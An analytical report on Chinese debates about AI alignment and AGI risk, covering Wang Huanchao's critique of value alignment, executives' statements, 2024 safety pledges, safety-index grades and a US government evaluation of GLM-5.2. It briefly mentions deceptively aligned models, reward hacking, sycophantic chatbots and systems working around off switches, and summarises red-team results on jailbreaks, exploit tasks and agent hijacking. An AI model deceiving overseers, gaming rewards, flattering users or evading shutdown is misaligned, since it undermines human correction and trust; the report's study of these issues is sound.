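In his 2026 essay *Value alignment is a pseudo concept*, Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at TRI, attacked the concept that Cao and Si had recommended. He said he was revising an article he had written two years earlier, in which he had wanted people to view alignment from "a developmental perspective". He now thought it better to admit that the idea had failed. Zilan Qian published an AI-generated English translation of the essay, with notes on where she disagreed.

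Wang starts with OpenAI's Superalignment team. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the company's computing power and four years to work out how to align superintelligence, but closed it after ten months. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, complained as he left that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Wang sees almost no progress since then and infers that engineering may be unable to solve the problem. Leike's complaint suggests a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had other priorities, since researchers who lose their resources can fail even at a problem that can be solved.

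In the essay, Wang mainly argues that alignment rests on three false assumptions. The first is that engineers can define human values. Wang relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued in 1958 that ultimate values such as liberty, equality and security conflict and that no common measure can rank them. Wang thinks RLHF reduces difficult ethical judgements to a set of preferences, and that constitutional AI does no better because it only writes down the conflict between values. He reports that a team at Berkeley found 67 principles in Anthropic's published constitution that contradicted one another, with no procedure for resolving the contradictions.

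Berlin's point counts against any company that claims to have found the correct ranking of values, but it doesn't address the problem that the Superalignment team was trying to solve. Even if every society on Earth agreed on what a superintelligent system should do, somebody would still have to build a system that did it and that allowed people to correct it. The standard argument for existential risk is about this task, which remains even if people agree only that they want to survive and be able to turn the machine off. Wang treats disagreement over whose values to use as if it settled whether engineers can reliably give a system any values.

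The second assumption is that somebody can speak for humanity. Wang objects that a few private companies on the American West Coast are drafting values for every civilization, a practice he calls "value ghostwriting". He asks whether Anthropic means fair procedures or a fair distribution of goods when it asks its model to be fair, and who decided.

This is the essay's strongest argument, and it applies beyond California. Chinese companies also choose how their models answer, within the political limits that the internet regulator sets. Wang names only American companies. His principle that every stakeholder should be present seems to require asking who drew those limits and whom they consulted, but he could hardly have asked that in public.

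The third assumption is that influence runs only from people to machines. Wang cites an MIT Media Lab study of 4,200 long-term users whose judgements about good writing and appropriate answers converged over 18 months towards the AI's mild, balanced style. He adds that schoolteachers in a Cambridge study had begun to notice ChatGPT's manner in their pupils' essays and called the result "reheated humans". If AI changes the preferences of the people who score it, their scores are no longer an independent standard. This is a good objection to Cao's confidence in human feedback.

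Wang's empirical claims are hard to check because he gives an institution and usually a month for each study, but no authors or titles. They also fit badly with his conclusion that alignment is mostly "theatre", a ritual that calms the public without reducing the danger. He reports, for instance, that full RLHF training lowered models' scores on some demanding tasks by 8.3 to 14.7 percent. If that is true, the training has a substantial effect on the models. If millions of users are drifting towards the style that alignment produced, then it has evidently shaped the models' behaviour quite effectively. His evidence instead supports the claims that alignment has drawbacks and that the wrong people may control it.

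In place of alignment he proposes deliberation, in which many parties discuss what AI should do and keep revising the answer. He asks for four changes:

- Public debate should drop dramatic terms such as "AGI" and "superintelligence" and deal with problems that people can observe now.
- Companies should disclose who drafted any document on AI values, who took part and how they resolved conflicts.
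- Social scientists, educators and psychologists should lead research on how AI changes people.
- Companies should publish their budgets, computing power and results for alignment in a form that outsiders can audit.

The second and fourth demands are practical and would help people who worry about extinction as much as those who don't. A company that had to report how much computing power it gave to safety would have found it harder to promise a fifth and deliver less. Neither demand depends on value alignment being a pseudo-concept, and an auditor could do little with an alignment budget if "alignment" had no meaning.

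The first demand bears most directly on AGI risk, and it is the least convincing. Wang fears that "the specter of a superintelligence that may never arrive" will distract people from present harm, a complaint Sheehan also recorded among Western critics. But a danger that people can't observe yet may still need years of preparation. Qian dislikes the terms "AGI" and "ASI", but she similarly argues in her notes that governments have to plan for abilities that don't exist yet, because policy takes time and AI moves fast.

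She also suspects that the complaint about lost performance is "a very China concern", because Chinese labs have fewer people, less money and less computing power than American ones. If she is right, that would explain why a researcher at a Chinese company might see alignment as a luxury that rich competitors use for publicity. A reply in the newsletter *Silicon Ranch* said that Wang had some legitimate frustrations but offered no better solution.

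### "Reassure the public and empower humanity"

TRI's newest general statement about AI is the slogan 让人放心，把人放大. Literally, it means that AI should put people's minds at ease and make people bigger. CGAIG's *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI Officially Released* (2026), a notice from a governance centre at Fudan, translates it as "reassure the public and empower humanity".

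The slogan extends an older one, "Tech for Good" (科技向善), which came from a project that Si started, according to CUHK's *Jason 个人信息* (2026). The older slogan also had two parts, which Tencent Research Institute's *Tech for Good* explains as releasing the potential of new technology to benefit most people and taking responsibility for preventing its misuse.

Yang Qingfeng and Li Kaiyang of Fudan University developed TRI's new slogan into a theory in *放心与放大* ("Reassurance and Amplification") (Yang and Li, 2026). Fudan released it in July 2026 alongside a longer report on the ethics of superintelligence. Yang and Li date the slogan to February 2026, but the Xinhua article they cite for it appeared on 27 January.

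The Tencent Research Institute takes warnings about AGI seriously. Its review of the risks includes the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training powerful models, the international safety report led by Yoshua Bengio, and the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, which had more than 130,000 signatures by the following February. The institute notes that the appeals for stricter control had no obvious effect and that competition between models became fiercer. It expects today's problems, such as opaque decisions and the weakening of human agency, to grow in an age of AGI.

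Yang and Li first reject the idea that narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence lie on a single continuum. They distinguish a tool, which responds to what its user enters, from an agent, which can infer goals, choose a strategy and set itself subgoals. People who treat an agent as a tool, they argue, will give it the wrong permissions and blame the wrong party when it fails. People who make the standard argument for existential risk start from a similar point, but they go on to ask whether such a system would resist correction. Yang and Li instead ask what happens to people when it becomes part of how they think.

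To answer, they borrow from "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a family wishes for money and receives it as compensation for the death of their son. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had used the same story to warn about machines that grant a wish literally, and this is still a common way to explain the alignment problem. Yang and Li use it to argue that AI's benefits carry hidden costs. They think these costs tend to arrive later than the benefits, affect something deeper than performance, and are harder for users to see than for designers. (They also say that in the story the cost comes before the wish is fulfilled, which is correct but doesn't match the first of these points.)

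A person who lets an AI draft every argument may write faster for years before noticing that he can no longer construct one himself. This harm is gradual and doesn't require a hostile AI. It could still become serious for a whole society, because people who have lost the habit of judgement would oversee a powerful system poorly. Yang and Li come close to linking this harm to loss of control but don't do so explicitly.

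Yang and Li agree with Wang that human values are uncertain and changeable, so nobody can program them into a system once and for all. Wang concludes that people should abandon the concept of value alignment. Yang and Li, following other Chinese scholars, conclude that people should instead understand it as a continuing negotiation that a system can take part in and adapt to. Much of this disagreement is about terminology, since what Wang calls "deliberation" is also a continuing negotiation. The substantive difference is that Wang wants people to do the negotiating, while Yang and Li are willing to let the system take part. Yang and Li don't discuss what would happen if the system negotiated in bad faith.

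Yang and Li also fear that superintelligence could become the final form of the "megamachine". The American historian Lewis Mumford used this term for a social order in which one centre of command directs a mass of interchangeable people, as in the building of the pyramids. With superintelligence, algorithms that nobody could hold to account would issue the commands, and people would serve as sources of data. In an extreme case, capital and computing power would combine into a monopoly that used its customers' data as raw material.

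The standard argument can miss this form of catastrophe, in which people lose control of their future to a small group that controls its machines very well. Better alignment in Cao's sense, where a system does what its developer wants, would then make matters worse. This concern also applies to Tencent, which has capital, computing power and the data of a very large number of users, though Yang and Li don't mention the company at this point.

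Their practical proposals divide along the lines of the slogan. To reassure people, a system must meet three conditions:

- **It is understandable.** Those affected can grasp the grounds for an important decision and how certain it is, even if the inside of the model stays opaque.
- **People can intervene.** They have the right and the ability to object, ask for a human review or stop the process.
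- **Someone is traceable.** The developers and users have settled beforehand who will answer for harm and how to correct it.

The examples are a refused loan, a removed post, a medical diagnosis and a recommended prison sentence. The conditions are sensible for cases like these, and a regulator could enforce them. They are less useful for AGI because they depend on a working off switch, as does the right to shut a system down in China's 2021 ethical norms. A law can require a company to install one, but engineers have to make sure that a capable system doesn't work around it.

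Yang and Li's test for "empowering" people is more original. They ask whether someone who has used an AI can still handle the same kind of problem without it, or has become irreversibly dependent. They add that a system should serve people's real interests and leave them able to judge and reflect for themselves. As an example of failure, they cite chatbots that flatter users by agreeing with their mistakes. Training on human approval can encourage this behavior, which is a reason not to rely on RLHF alone.

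A company could measure the first of these by testing programmers with and without an assistant over several years. The result might be unwelcome because dependence is good for business, as Bai had noted two years earlier in a chapter on AI companions. The slogan doesn't commit Tencent to running such a test. Yang and Li named TRI as an invited partner in their project, but according to a closing note, the academic views are theirs and don't represent the institute's position.

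## What do the leaders of Chinese AI companies say about AGI and its dangers?

Leaders of Chinese AI companies say openly that they want to build AGI, but say much less about its dangers. Between September 2025 and July 2026 they talked mostly about technical progress, markets and chips. The bluntest warning came from a DeepSeek researcher who was worried about jobs.

Tencent's policy staff and chief AI scientist have emphasized different things. The Tencent Research Institute has called value alignment a core issue for large models. In June 2026, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at a company event in Beijing that his personal goal was to establish "a long-term AGI organisation" in China. According to NDTV, he thought this would take investment in basic research, products and frontier exploration. He also described a market potentially worth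 trillions of dollars, and suggested that China's advantage might lie in smaller, efficient models that handle everyday tasks reliably.

NDTV's account doesn't mention a date for AGI or any danger from it. The omission is weak evidence of Yao's views, because he was sharing the stage with an executive from Tencent's cloud business, senior Beijing officials took part, and a short news story leaves out most of what a speaker says.

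### Alibaba's three stages

There is better evidence for Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, because Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) contains a full transcript of his speech on superintelligence. He gave it on 24 September 2025 at Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou, to an audience of software developers. Wu said that AGI now appeared inevitable and would be only a beginning, since AI would go on to surpass human cognition and improve itself. He described three stages:

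1. **Learning from people.** Models absorb the text that people have put on the internet and learn to converse and reason.
2. **Assisting people.** AI breaks a task into steps, uses software and devices, and acts in the real world. Wu thought the industry had reached this stage.
3. **Surpassing people.** AI learns from raw data about the physical world, where it now relies on human summaries. It also builds its own training infrastructure and upgrades its own architecture.

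Liu, Gao and their co-authors had written in 2021 that the critical point would come when machines could design AI. Wu described this as the moment humanity would press the "accelerator". In his second stage, AI works towards goals that people define. He didn't say who would define the goals in the third stage, the question that worries people who make the standard argument for existential risk.

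Wu came closest to discussing AGI's dangers near the end, when he asked how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own. He said he was optimistic, and gave the example of a programmer who enters one instruction and has a finished system the next morning. But the example assumes that the machine will do what it is told, and the danger is that it might not. He named no danger, proposed no safeguard and gave no date for superintelligence.

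In the speech, Wu predicted that only five or six giant cloud platforms might survive worldwide, and confirmed that Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan on AI infrastructure over three years. Alibaba sells computing power, so it has an obvious reason to present superintelligence as both certain and pleasant. Even so, *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) called the speech the first time that a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence, after years of cautious talk about AI as a useful tool.

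Wu's use of "AGI" also shifted. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025) reports that he told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 7 November that AGI was already a reality and that the industry was entering the second of three stages. In September he had called the second stage "autonomous action" and said AGI was still ahead. AI can't have changed that much in six weeks, so Wu was probably using the word more loosely, and his statements are a poor guide to when Alibaba expects AI to match people.

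Some of Alibaba's researchers were meanwhile working on the problem their chief executive left out of his speech to customers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes a January 2025 paper from the company's DAMO Academy on superalignment, the task of controlling systems more capable than their overseers. The researchers found that a debate between two strong models could help a weaker model learn to supervise.

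### Z.ai and MiniMax

Six days after Wu's speech, Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), was much more guarded about superintelligence. Reporters asked him about it as the company released its GLM-4.6 model, a week after OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted it could arrive by the end of the decade. Zhang said the concept was too vague for a specific timeline, according to Business Day's *China AI start-up downplays artificial superintelligence* (2025). He thought superintelligence might exist by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects.

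Zhang was predicting that superintelligence, as usually defined, would not arrive by 2030, and The Standard reported his remarks that way in its headline, *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*. He was sceptical about the date and the definition, which leaves open whether he thinks such a system would be safe.

Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, sounded far more ambitious in a letter to employees on 11 July 2026. He announced a plan called "Touch High", under which the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term commercial gains. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, as quoted in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. Tang set four priorities:

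- **Long tasks:** AI should manage large engineering projects as well as answer questions.
- **Autonomous agents:** "digital employees" should debate, review one another's code and allocate resources.
- **Full self-training:** AI systems should create new knowledge by playing against one another.
- **Safety governance:** the constraints on a model should grow stronger as its abilities grow.

English reports translate the fourth item differently. The Standard writes "ultimate security governance", while TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) has "extreme safety governance". Both are presumably translating *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". The letter's choice of research suggests that Tang meant safety. He singled out mechanistic interpretability, which studies the logic behind a model's decisions. This research would help a company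 find out whether a capable model has goals that nobody intended, but it isn't needed to keep hackers out or to filter political content.

Tang therefore comes closer than Wu or Yao to a technical remedy for loss of control, although he does not name that danger in either report. His third priority would reduce people's role in training, which would make the fourth more urgent. If the safety work fell behind, Z.ai would have to decide whether to slow the self-training, and neither report mentions a rule for that case.

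The letter also had a financial context. Webull reported that Yan Junjie, founder of MiniMax, had published a letter the day before in which he went "all in" on AGI. Both companies had just raised more money, and restrictions on the sale of some of their shares were ending. Tang and Yan addressed their employees, but they must have known that shareholders deciding whether to sell would also read the letters.

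### What Liang Wenfeng told investors

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public, so his reported remarks to investors attracted a lot of attention when they leaked in July 2026. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates the conversation to 20 May. The exact wording is unreliable because a Chinese transcript that circulated online carries a notice that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and Sinocism (2026) translated a version that a Chinese outlet had lightly edited.

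The gist of the leaked remarks is probably genuine. A source told the South China Morning Post that Liang had repeatedly stressed his commitment to AGI in an online meeting with investors (*How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*). DeepSeek also reacted as though the leak mattered, telling potential investors in its next funding round that the deal was on hold days after the remarks spread, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026).

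In the transcript, Liang says that the founders began with great goodwill towards the world and thought their work would be useful to humanity. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that he called AGI the company's "main quest" and wanted to put nearly all its resources into finding the upper limit of machine intelligence. He thought learning was the route to AGI. Today's models depend heavily on data people have prepared, and Liang wants models that keep acquiring knowledge by themselves. He admitted that his team didn't yet know how to achieve this, and ChinaTalk gives no date for AGI.

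He also expected AI research to reach a stage of "self-iteration", after which AI systems would work out how to control robots in the physical world. Liang evidently sees self-iteration as a way to solve further research problems. So Liang, Wu and Tang all hope that AI will take over at least part of its own development. The usual worry is that people would no longer be able to check a system that kept redesigning itself.

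Liang did discuss one threat, a shortage of chips. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that he wanted 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. He expected Huawei's capacity to remain too small for at least three years. His remedy was to help build up Chinese hardware, and ChinaTalk adds that he mentioned being able to "acquire some noncompliant chips" in the meantime. The shortage threatens DeepSeek's plans and Chinese technological independence, but someone who feared AGI might welcome the delay.

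ChinaTalk reports that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. The prospective investors asked most often about training models on Chinese chips. The meeting is good evidence of Liang's commercial and technical priorities, but weaker evidence of his private view of extinction risk, because nobody seems to have asked him about it.

His apparent silence still matters because of how DeepSeek releases its models. ChinaTalk thinks Liang implicitly assumed AGI would be open. A company that planned to let anyone download AGI would have only one chance, before release, to find out whether it was dangerous. One would expect the company's founder to have a view on what tests the system should pass before then, even if an investor meeting isn't the place to explain it.

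### A warning from inside DeepSeek

Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, had been much gloomier about six months before Liang's meeting. On 7 November 2025, Liang sent Chen to a panel with the founders of five other Hangzhou technology companies, at the same Wuzhen conference where Wu spoke about AGI. RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025) describes the government-organized event as DeepSeek's first public appearance in almost a year.

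Chen said that he was extremely positive about the technology but viewed its likely effect on society negatively. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) gives his forecast in three periods:

| Period | What Chen expected | What technology companies should do |
|---|---|---|
| Next 3 to 5 years | A "honeymoon" in which people solve harder problems with AI | Spread the technology and make it useful to everyone |
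| 5 to 10 years | AI replaces some jobs and unemployment rises | Warn society which jobs and skills are losing value |
| 10 to 20 years | AI replaces labour widely and may destabilize the social order | Protect people and help to rebuild society |

RTHK quotes Chen as saying that AI could take over the rest of human work in the last period of his forecast. That would imply AGI by about 2045, though his forecast was about labour and he doesn't seem to have given a date for AGI itself.

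He argued that this revolution would differ from earlier ones. Earlier machines were tools that people directed, and the workers they displaced could move to jobs that still needed a human mind. AI could become an independent intelligence and might surpass people, so it may not create enough new jobs to replace those it destroys. This is a serious argument, but it holds only if machines can do the work, do it more cheaply than people, and serve customers who don't mind the absence of a human.

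People who make the standard argument for existential risk also start from Chen's premise that AI can become an independent intelligence that surpasses us, and they ask whether it will do what we want. Chen instead asked what people would do without work. He said that companies should ensure human safety in the last period, but the reports don't connect this to a machine that escapes control.

Chen's remedy depends on companies acting against their own interests. They might readily tell the public which jobs their products will destroy, since this also advertises the products to employers. It is harder to imagine them helping to rebuild society. Chen didn't explain how DeepSeek could help, or why people would trust the companies that had disrupted society in the first place.

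### Who names which danger?

| Speaker | Expected date | Danger named | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Deli, DeepSeek | AI may do all human work in 10 to 20 years | Unemployment, social disorder | Companies warn and protect society |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | None reported | Shortage of chips | Chinese hardware |
| Tang Jie, Z.ai | None reported | None reported | Interpretability; constraints that grow with ability |
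| Zhang Peng, Z.ai | Partial superintelligence by 2030 | None reported | None reported |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | AGI inevitable, later "present"; no date for superintelligence | None | None |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | None reported | None reported | None reported |

On these occasions, none of the six named extinction, loss of control or the deliberate misuse of AI as a danger. Chen named a social danger and Liang a commercial one with a political side. Tang is hard to classify, because wanting stronger constraints on stronger models presumably means fearing something that weaker constraints would allow. The other three named no danger as far as the record shows. This is more certain for Wu, whose whole speech is on record, than for Yao and Zhang, whose remarks are known only from short news reports.

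These people may have discussed catastrophe in places the table does not cover. Their companies have at least signed statements about safety. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were among the 17 firms that signed the December 2024 pledge, and Z.ai had already joined the commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, as South China Morning Post's *China's Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* reported.

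### Why do they say so little?

The simplest explanation is that many of these leaders aren't worried. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at Shanghai's World AI Conference that July. It reports that Chinese laboratories generally used "AGI" to mean a system "smart enough to do human work" and saw it as one long-term goal among several. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. The paper's sources are mostly unnamed and may not be typical, but Liang's and Wu's remarks fit its account well.

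Chinese developers may also see the danger as remote because they are behind. In January 2026 Tang, Yao, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, spoke at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing, which ChinaTalk covered in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Longport's summary put China's chance of taking the lead at no more than 20 percent and discussed how it might overtake. Developers who expect American companies to build AGI first may think those companies will also meet its dangers first, but a company that copies a dangerous method takes on the same danger.

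**Commercial motives** probably matter too. Wu was selling cloud services, Liang was talking to investors, and Tang and Yan wrote just as some of their shareholders became free to sell. None had much to gain then by talking about catastrophe. But American companies also have customers and investors, and NDTV notes that Anthropic had recently warned that AI might soon improve itself without human oversight. Commercial pressure therefore can't be the whole explanation unless it works differently in China. It might, because Chinese developers depend more on giving their models away, and it is awkward to call a model dangerous while offering it to everyone.

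A related explanation is that executives see safety as the regulator's job. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories treat it mainly as compliance, and that the authorities concentrate on politically sensitive content. A company that already finds these rules burdensome has little reason to adopt others voluntarily. Several people told the researchers that American chip controls made matters worse by leaving less computing power for safety tests. This may be true, but it is also a convenient argument for anyone who wants more chips, and a company could just as easily use the extra chips for training.

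**Political caution at home** is harder to assess. The state evidently has no general ban on gloomy talk about AI, since senior officials engage in it themselves. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, and that nobody can accelerate with confidence if the brakes don't work. In *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview printed in the state newspaper China Daily, a *People's Daily* commentator asked the scientist Zeng Yi why safety should come first.

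Unemployment may be a more sensitive topic than loss of control. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, wrote that Chen had touched on something Beijing had spent years trying to bury. If she is right, Chen, a DeepSeek employee, spoke about the more sensitive danger on a government stage but said little about loss of control, which a vice premier had raised. This counts against censorship as the main reason for the silence about loss of control. Entrepreneurs may still be more cautious than officials, particularly if their company has become a national symbol.

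The suspended funding round shows that publicity can harm a company, but it isn't clear evidence of political pressure. ChinaTalk reports that Liang himself paused the round because he was furious about the leak. The remarks that spread were about competition with the United States, so the episode gives executives a reason to avoid talking about rivalry and chips, but it is weak evidence of whether they could safely discuss extinction.

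Caution about political reactions abroad has received less attention, and the leak offers some evidence of it. Within days, Transformer, an American newsletter on AI policy, used Liang's complaint about chips to argue for tighter export controls. It also cited Chinese companies' safety practices and their release of model weights as reasons for Washington to act. Graylin and colleagues found that Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying to get off American lists of restricted firms. An executive in that position who said that his models might one day escape human control could expect members of Congress to quote him.

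Finally, OODA Loop observes that many Chinese founders tend to avoid the media and concentrate on building models. This explains why there are so few statements to examine, but not why Wu said nothing about danger in a long speech about superintelligence.

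## What have Chinese AI companies promised and done about severe risks?

Chinese AI companies promised more about safety in two 2024 pledges than their leaders' speeches suggest. But by June 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek hadn't published a framework explaining when they would hold a model back. Z.ai then delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Moonshot trained a new model in October to be worse at hacking. Both companies were trying to prevent cyberattacks, and neither step dealt with loss of control.

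### The pledges of 2024

The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) launched its "AI Safety Commitments" on 24 December 2024. Concordia AI names eight of the 17 signatories: the start-ups DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, the large technology companies Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, and iFlytek, an older AI company. They agreed to look for risks and reduce them throughout a model's development, and they made six specific promises:

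1. Give resources to dedicated safety teams.
2. Test models rigorously, for example by red-teaming.
3. Strengthen data security.
4. Make AI software and hardware more secure.
5. Be more open and allow outside oversight.
6. Advance research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and for AI in robots.

The third and fourth promises cover ordinary information security, which a company with customers would want anyway. The sixth is the most forward-looking. The second, on red-teaming, could matter most for severe risks, but only if companies test for those risks. A company could red-team a chatbot for years without testing whether it helps people build weapons.

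A signatory could also keep all six promises and still release a dangerous model, because none of them covers what to do when a test goes badly. There is also no penalty for breaking them. CAICT asked the companies to report on their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. It pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks and encouraged signatories to share their own methods of assessing risk. Concordia AI took this as a sign of serious intent, which is reasonable because a Chinese developer has good reason to answer a letter from the industry ministry's think tank. But a private report to CAICT doesn't let anyone else check whether a company has kept its promises.

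The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments and companies announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, place more emphasis on the kind of thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI used. For example, a developer might decide in advance not to release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Managers then don't have to make the choice in the week of a launch, when they have strong reasons to be optimistic. By Concordia AI's count, three Chinese firms, including Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments, which are also voluntary.

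### Frameworks and grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest outside comparison of these companies. Its summer edition covers nine developers and 37 indicators. The institute gathered public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026, and seven experts graded each company in six areas. The panel included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zeng Yi, the Beijing scientist whom China Daily had interviewed about superintelligence. The grades below are averages of the experts' marks and include Anthropic, the highest-ranked company, for comparison.

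| Area | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F | D- | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F | D | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- | D | D- |
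| **Overall** | **C+** | **D-** | **D-** | **F** | **F** | **F** |

DeepSeek failed, along with the American company xAI and Europe's Mistral. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did slightly better. Z.ai and DeepSeek both fell from a D in the previous edition.

The institute found that none of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, even though Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier. The index attributes the three companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to voluntary action. It also urges them to stop leaving existential safety entirely to the government, which it calls "complete passivity".

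Leaving safety to the government has some merit if the law covers the danger in question, because a law applies to every company, and one that restricts only itself may achieve nothing except losing customers to its rivals. Graylin and colleagues reported that the Chinese authorities concentrated on politically sensitive content. A company may therefore pass the government's tests without learning anything about whether its model can attack a power station.

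Published frameworks also have weaknesses. Anthropic has retreated from a promise to pause, and the Future of Life Institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have too. No company did better than D+ on existential safety. The leading American companies are well ahead of the Chinese ones in testing and disclosure, but the experts didn't think anyone had a good plan for controlling superintelligence.

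The index is better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. Z.ai returned the institute's survey, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. A company that tests its models for severe risks but tells only the regulator will look much the same to the experts as one that doesn't test at all. One indicator, whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, measures agreement with a political position. The institute did credit Z.ai with having ways to respond to incidents and to limit threats from models used inside the company, and Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than its peers about how prone its models were to misaligned behaviour.

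DeepSeek does some safety research too, despite its F. In October 2026 Concordia AI covered the company's work on "reward hacking" by agents, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task properly. This is a small, present-day version of the problem behind the standard argument for existential risk, although DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to want agents that work as intended.

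Promises about safety teams are hard to judge from outside, as ByteDance's case shows. TechNode reports that the company has created a top-level department for AI data and safety, alongside Seed and the video app Douyin. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. A department at this level should be able to get its concerns heard more easily than a small team inside a product group.

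But the department reportedly grew out of a data team that ByteDance set up in 2023, and most of its described work is still finding, generating, cleaning and checking the quality of data. TechNode mentions no tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Good data can make a model safer, for instance if engineers leave out dangerous material, but it also makes a model better in general, so the new department may have little to do with severe risks.

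### The risks that Alibaba Cloud and CAICT listed

Alibaba Cloud helped to write one of the more detailed accounts of what Chinese industry means by the safety of large models. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT (2024), in *大模型安全研究报告* ("Foundation Model Safety Research Report"), worked with around 30 industry bodies. They open by saying that the race ChatGPT started is moving AI from narrow, weak intelligence towards general, strong intelligence. They then divide a model into four parts and list the main risks in each:

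- **Training data:** unlawful collection, illegal or harmful content, deliberate poisoning, poor quality and lack of variety.
- **The model itself:** failure in unusual situations or under attack, invented facts, bias, and decisions that nobody can explain.
- **The platform:** flaws in machine-learning software, development tools, system design and plug-ins.
- **Applications:** illegal or harmful output, data leaks and malicious users.

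The list doesn't include loss of control or extinction. It covers malicious use in one general sentence about people who break ethical norms or the law. The preface mentions a more specific danger, that large models enable ordinary people to carry out cyberattacks, but the list doesn't develop it.

How they chose the main risks partly explains the omission. They define a main risk as one that is both likely and severe, and a general risk as the opposite. An event that is unlikely but would kill millions of people fits neither definition. Many people who worry about AI see extinction this way, as most people see a nuclear meltdown. Because the method leaves out such events, it will produce a reassuring list however dangerous the technology is.

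Alibaba Cloud and CAICT discuss value alignment mainly as a way to stop models from inventing facts, alongside methods such as letting the model look things up. They also note that training on human ratings may reward deceptive strategies, so that a model is only "deceptively" aligned, a problem that Cao Jianfeng of the Tencent Research Institute passed over in the same year. They call for more reliable techniques but don't discuss what a much more capable model might do with a deceptive strategy.

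Some of their practical advice would help against loss of control anyway. Like OWASP, they want to limit permissions, in this case those of plug-ins, and they want a person to approve important actions such as deleting email.

The second half covers the use of large models to defend computer networks. It rates the automated discovery of software flaws at "L1", which it describes as early research, because models raised too many false alarms and struggled with new kinds of attack. Within two years, Chinese companies were holding models back because the models had become too good at finding software flaws.

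### Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. The company published no results for the model's cyber ability, safeguards or resistance to attackers who try to hijack an agent, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers.

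CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. Overall it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber ability it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, against 38 percent for Opus 4.8 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview, a more powerful Anthropic model.

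The safeguards gave mixed results:

| Test | What CAISI did | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | Made 30 requests with an openly harmful purpose | Refused most, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks |
| Building attacks as an agent | Set 10 exploit-development tasks | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology | Asked questions related to misuse | Answered less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones |
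| Hijacking of agents | Tried 31 publicly known attacks | None succeeded |

The first two rows suggest that the model had learned to recognize criminal wording better than the crime being requested. This is partly because the problem is hard, and not just because of neglect. Security engineers build attacks for legitimate reasons, and their requests can look the same as a thief's. The biology result is less alarming than it sounds, because CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct.

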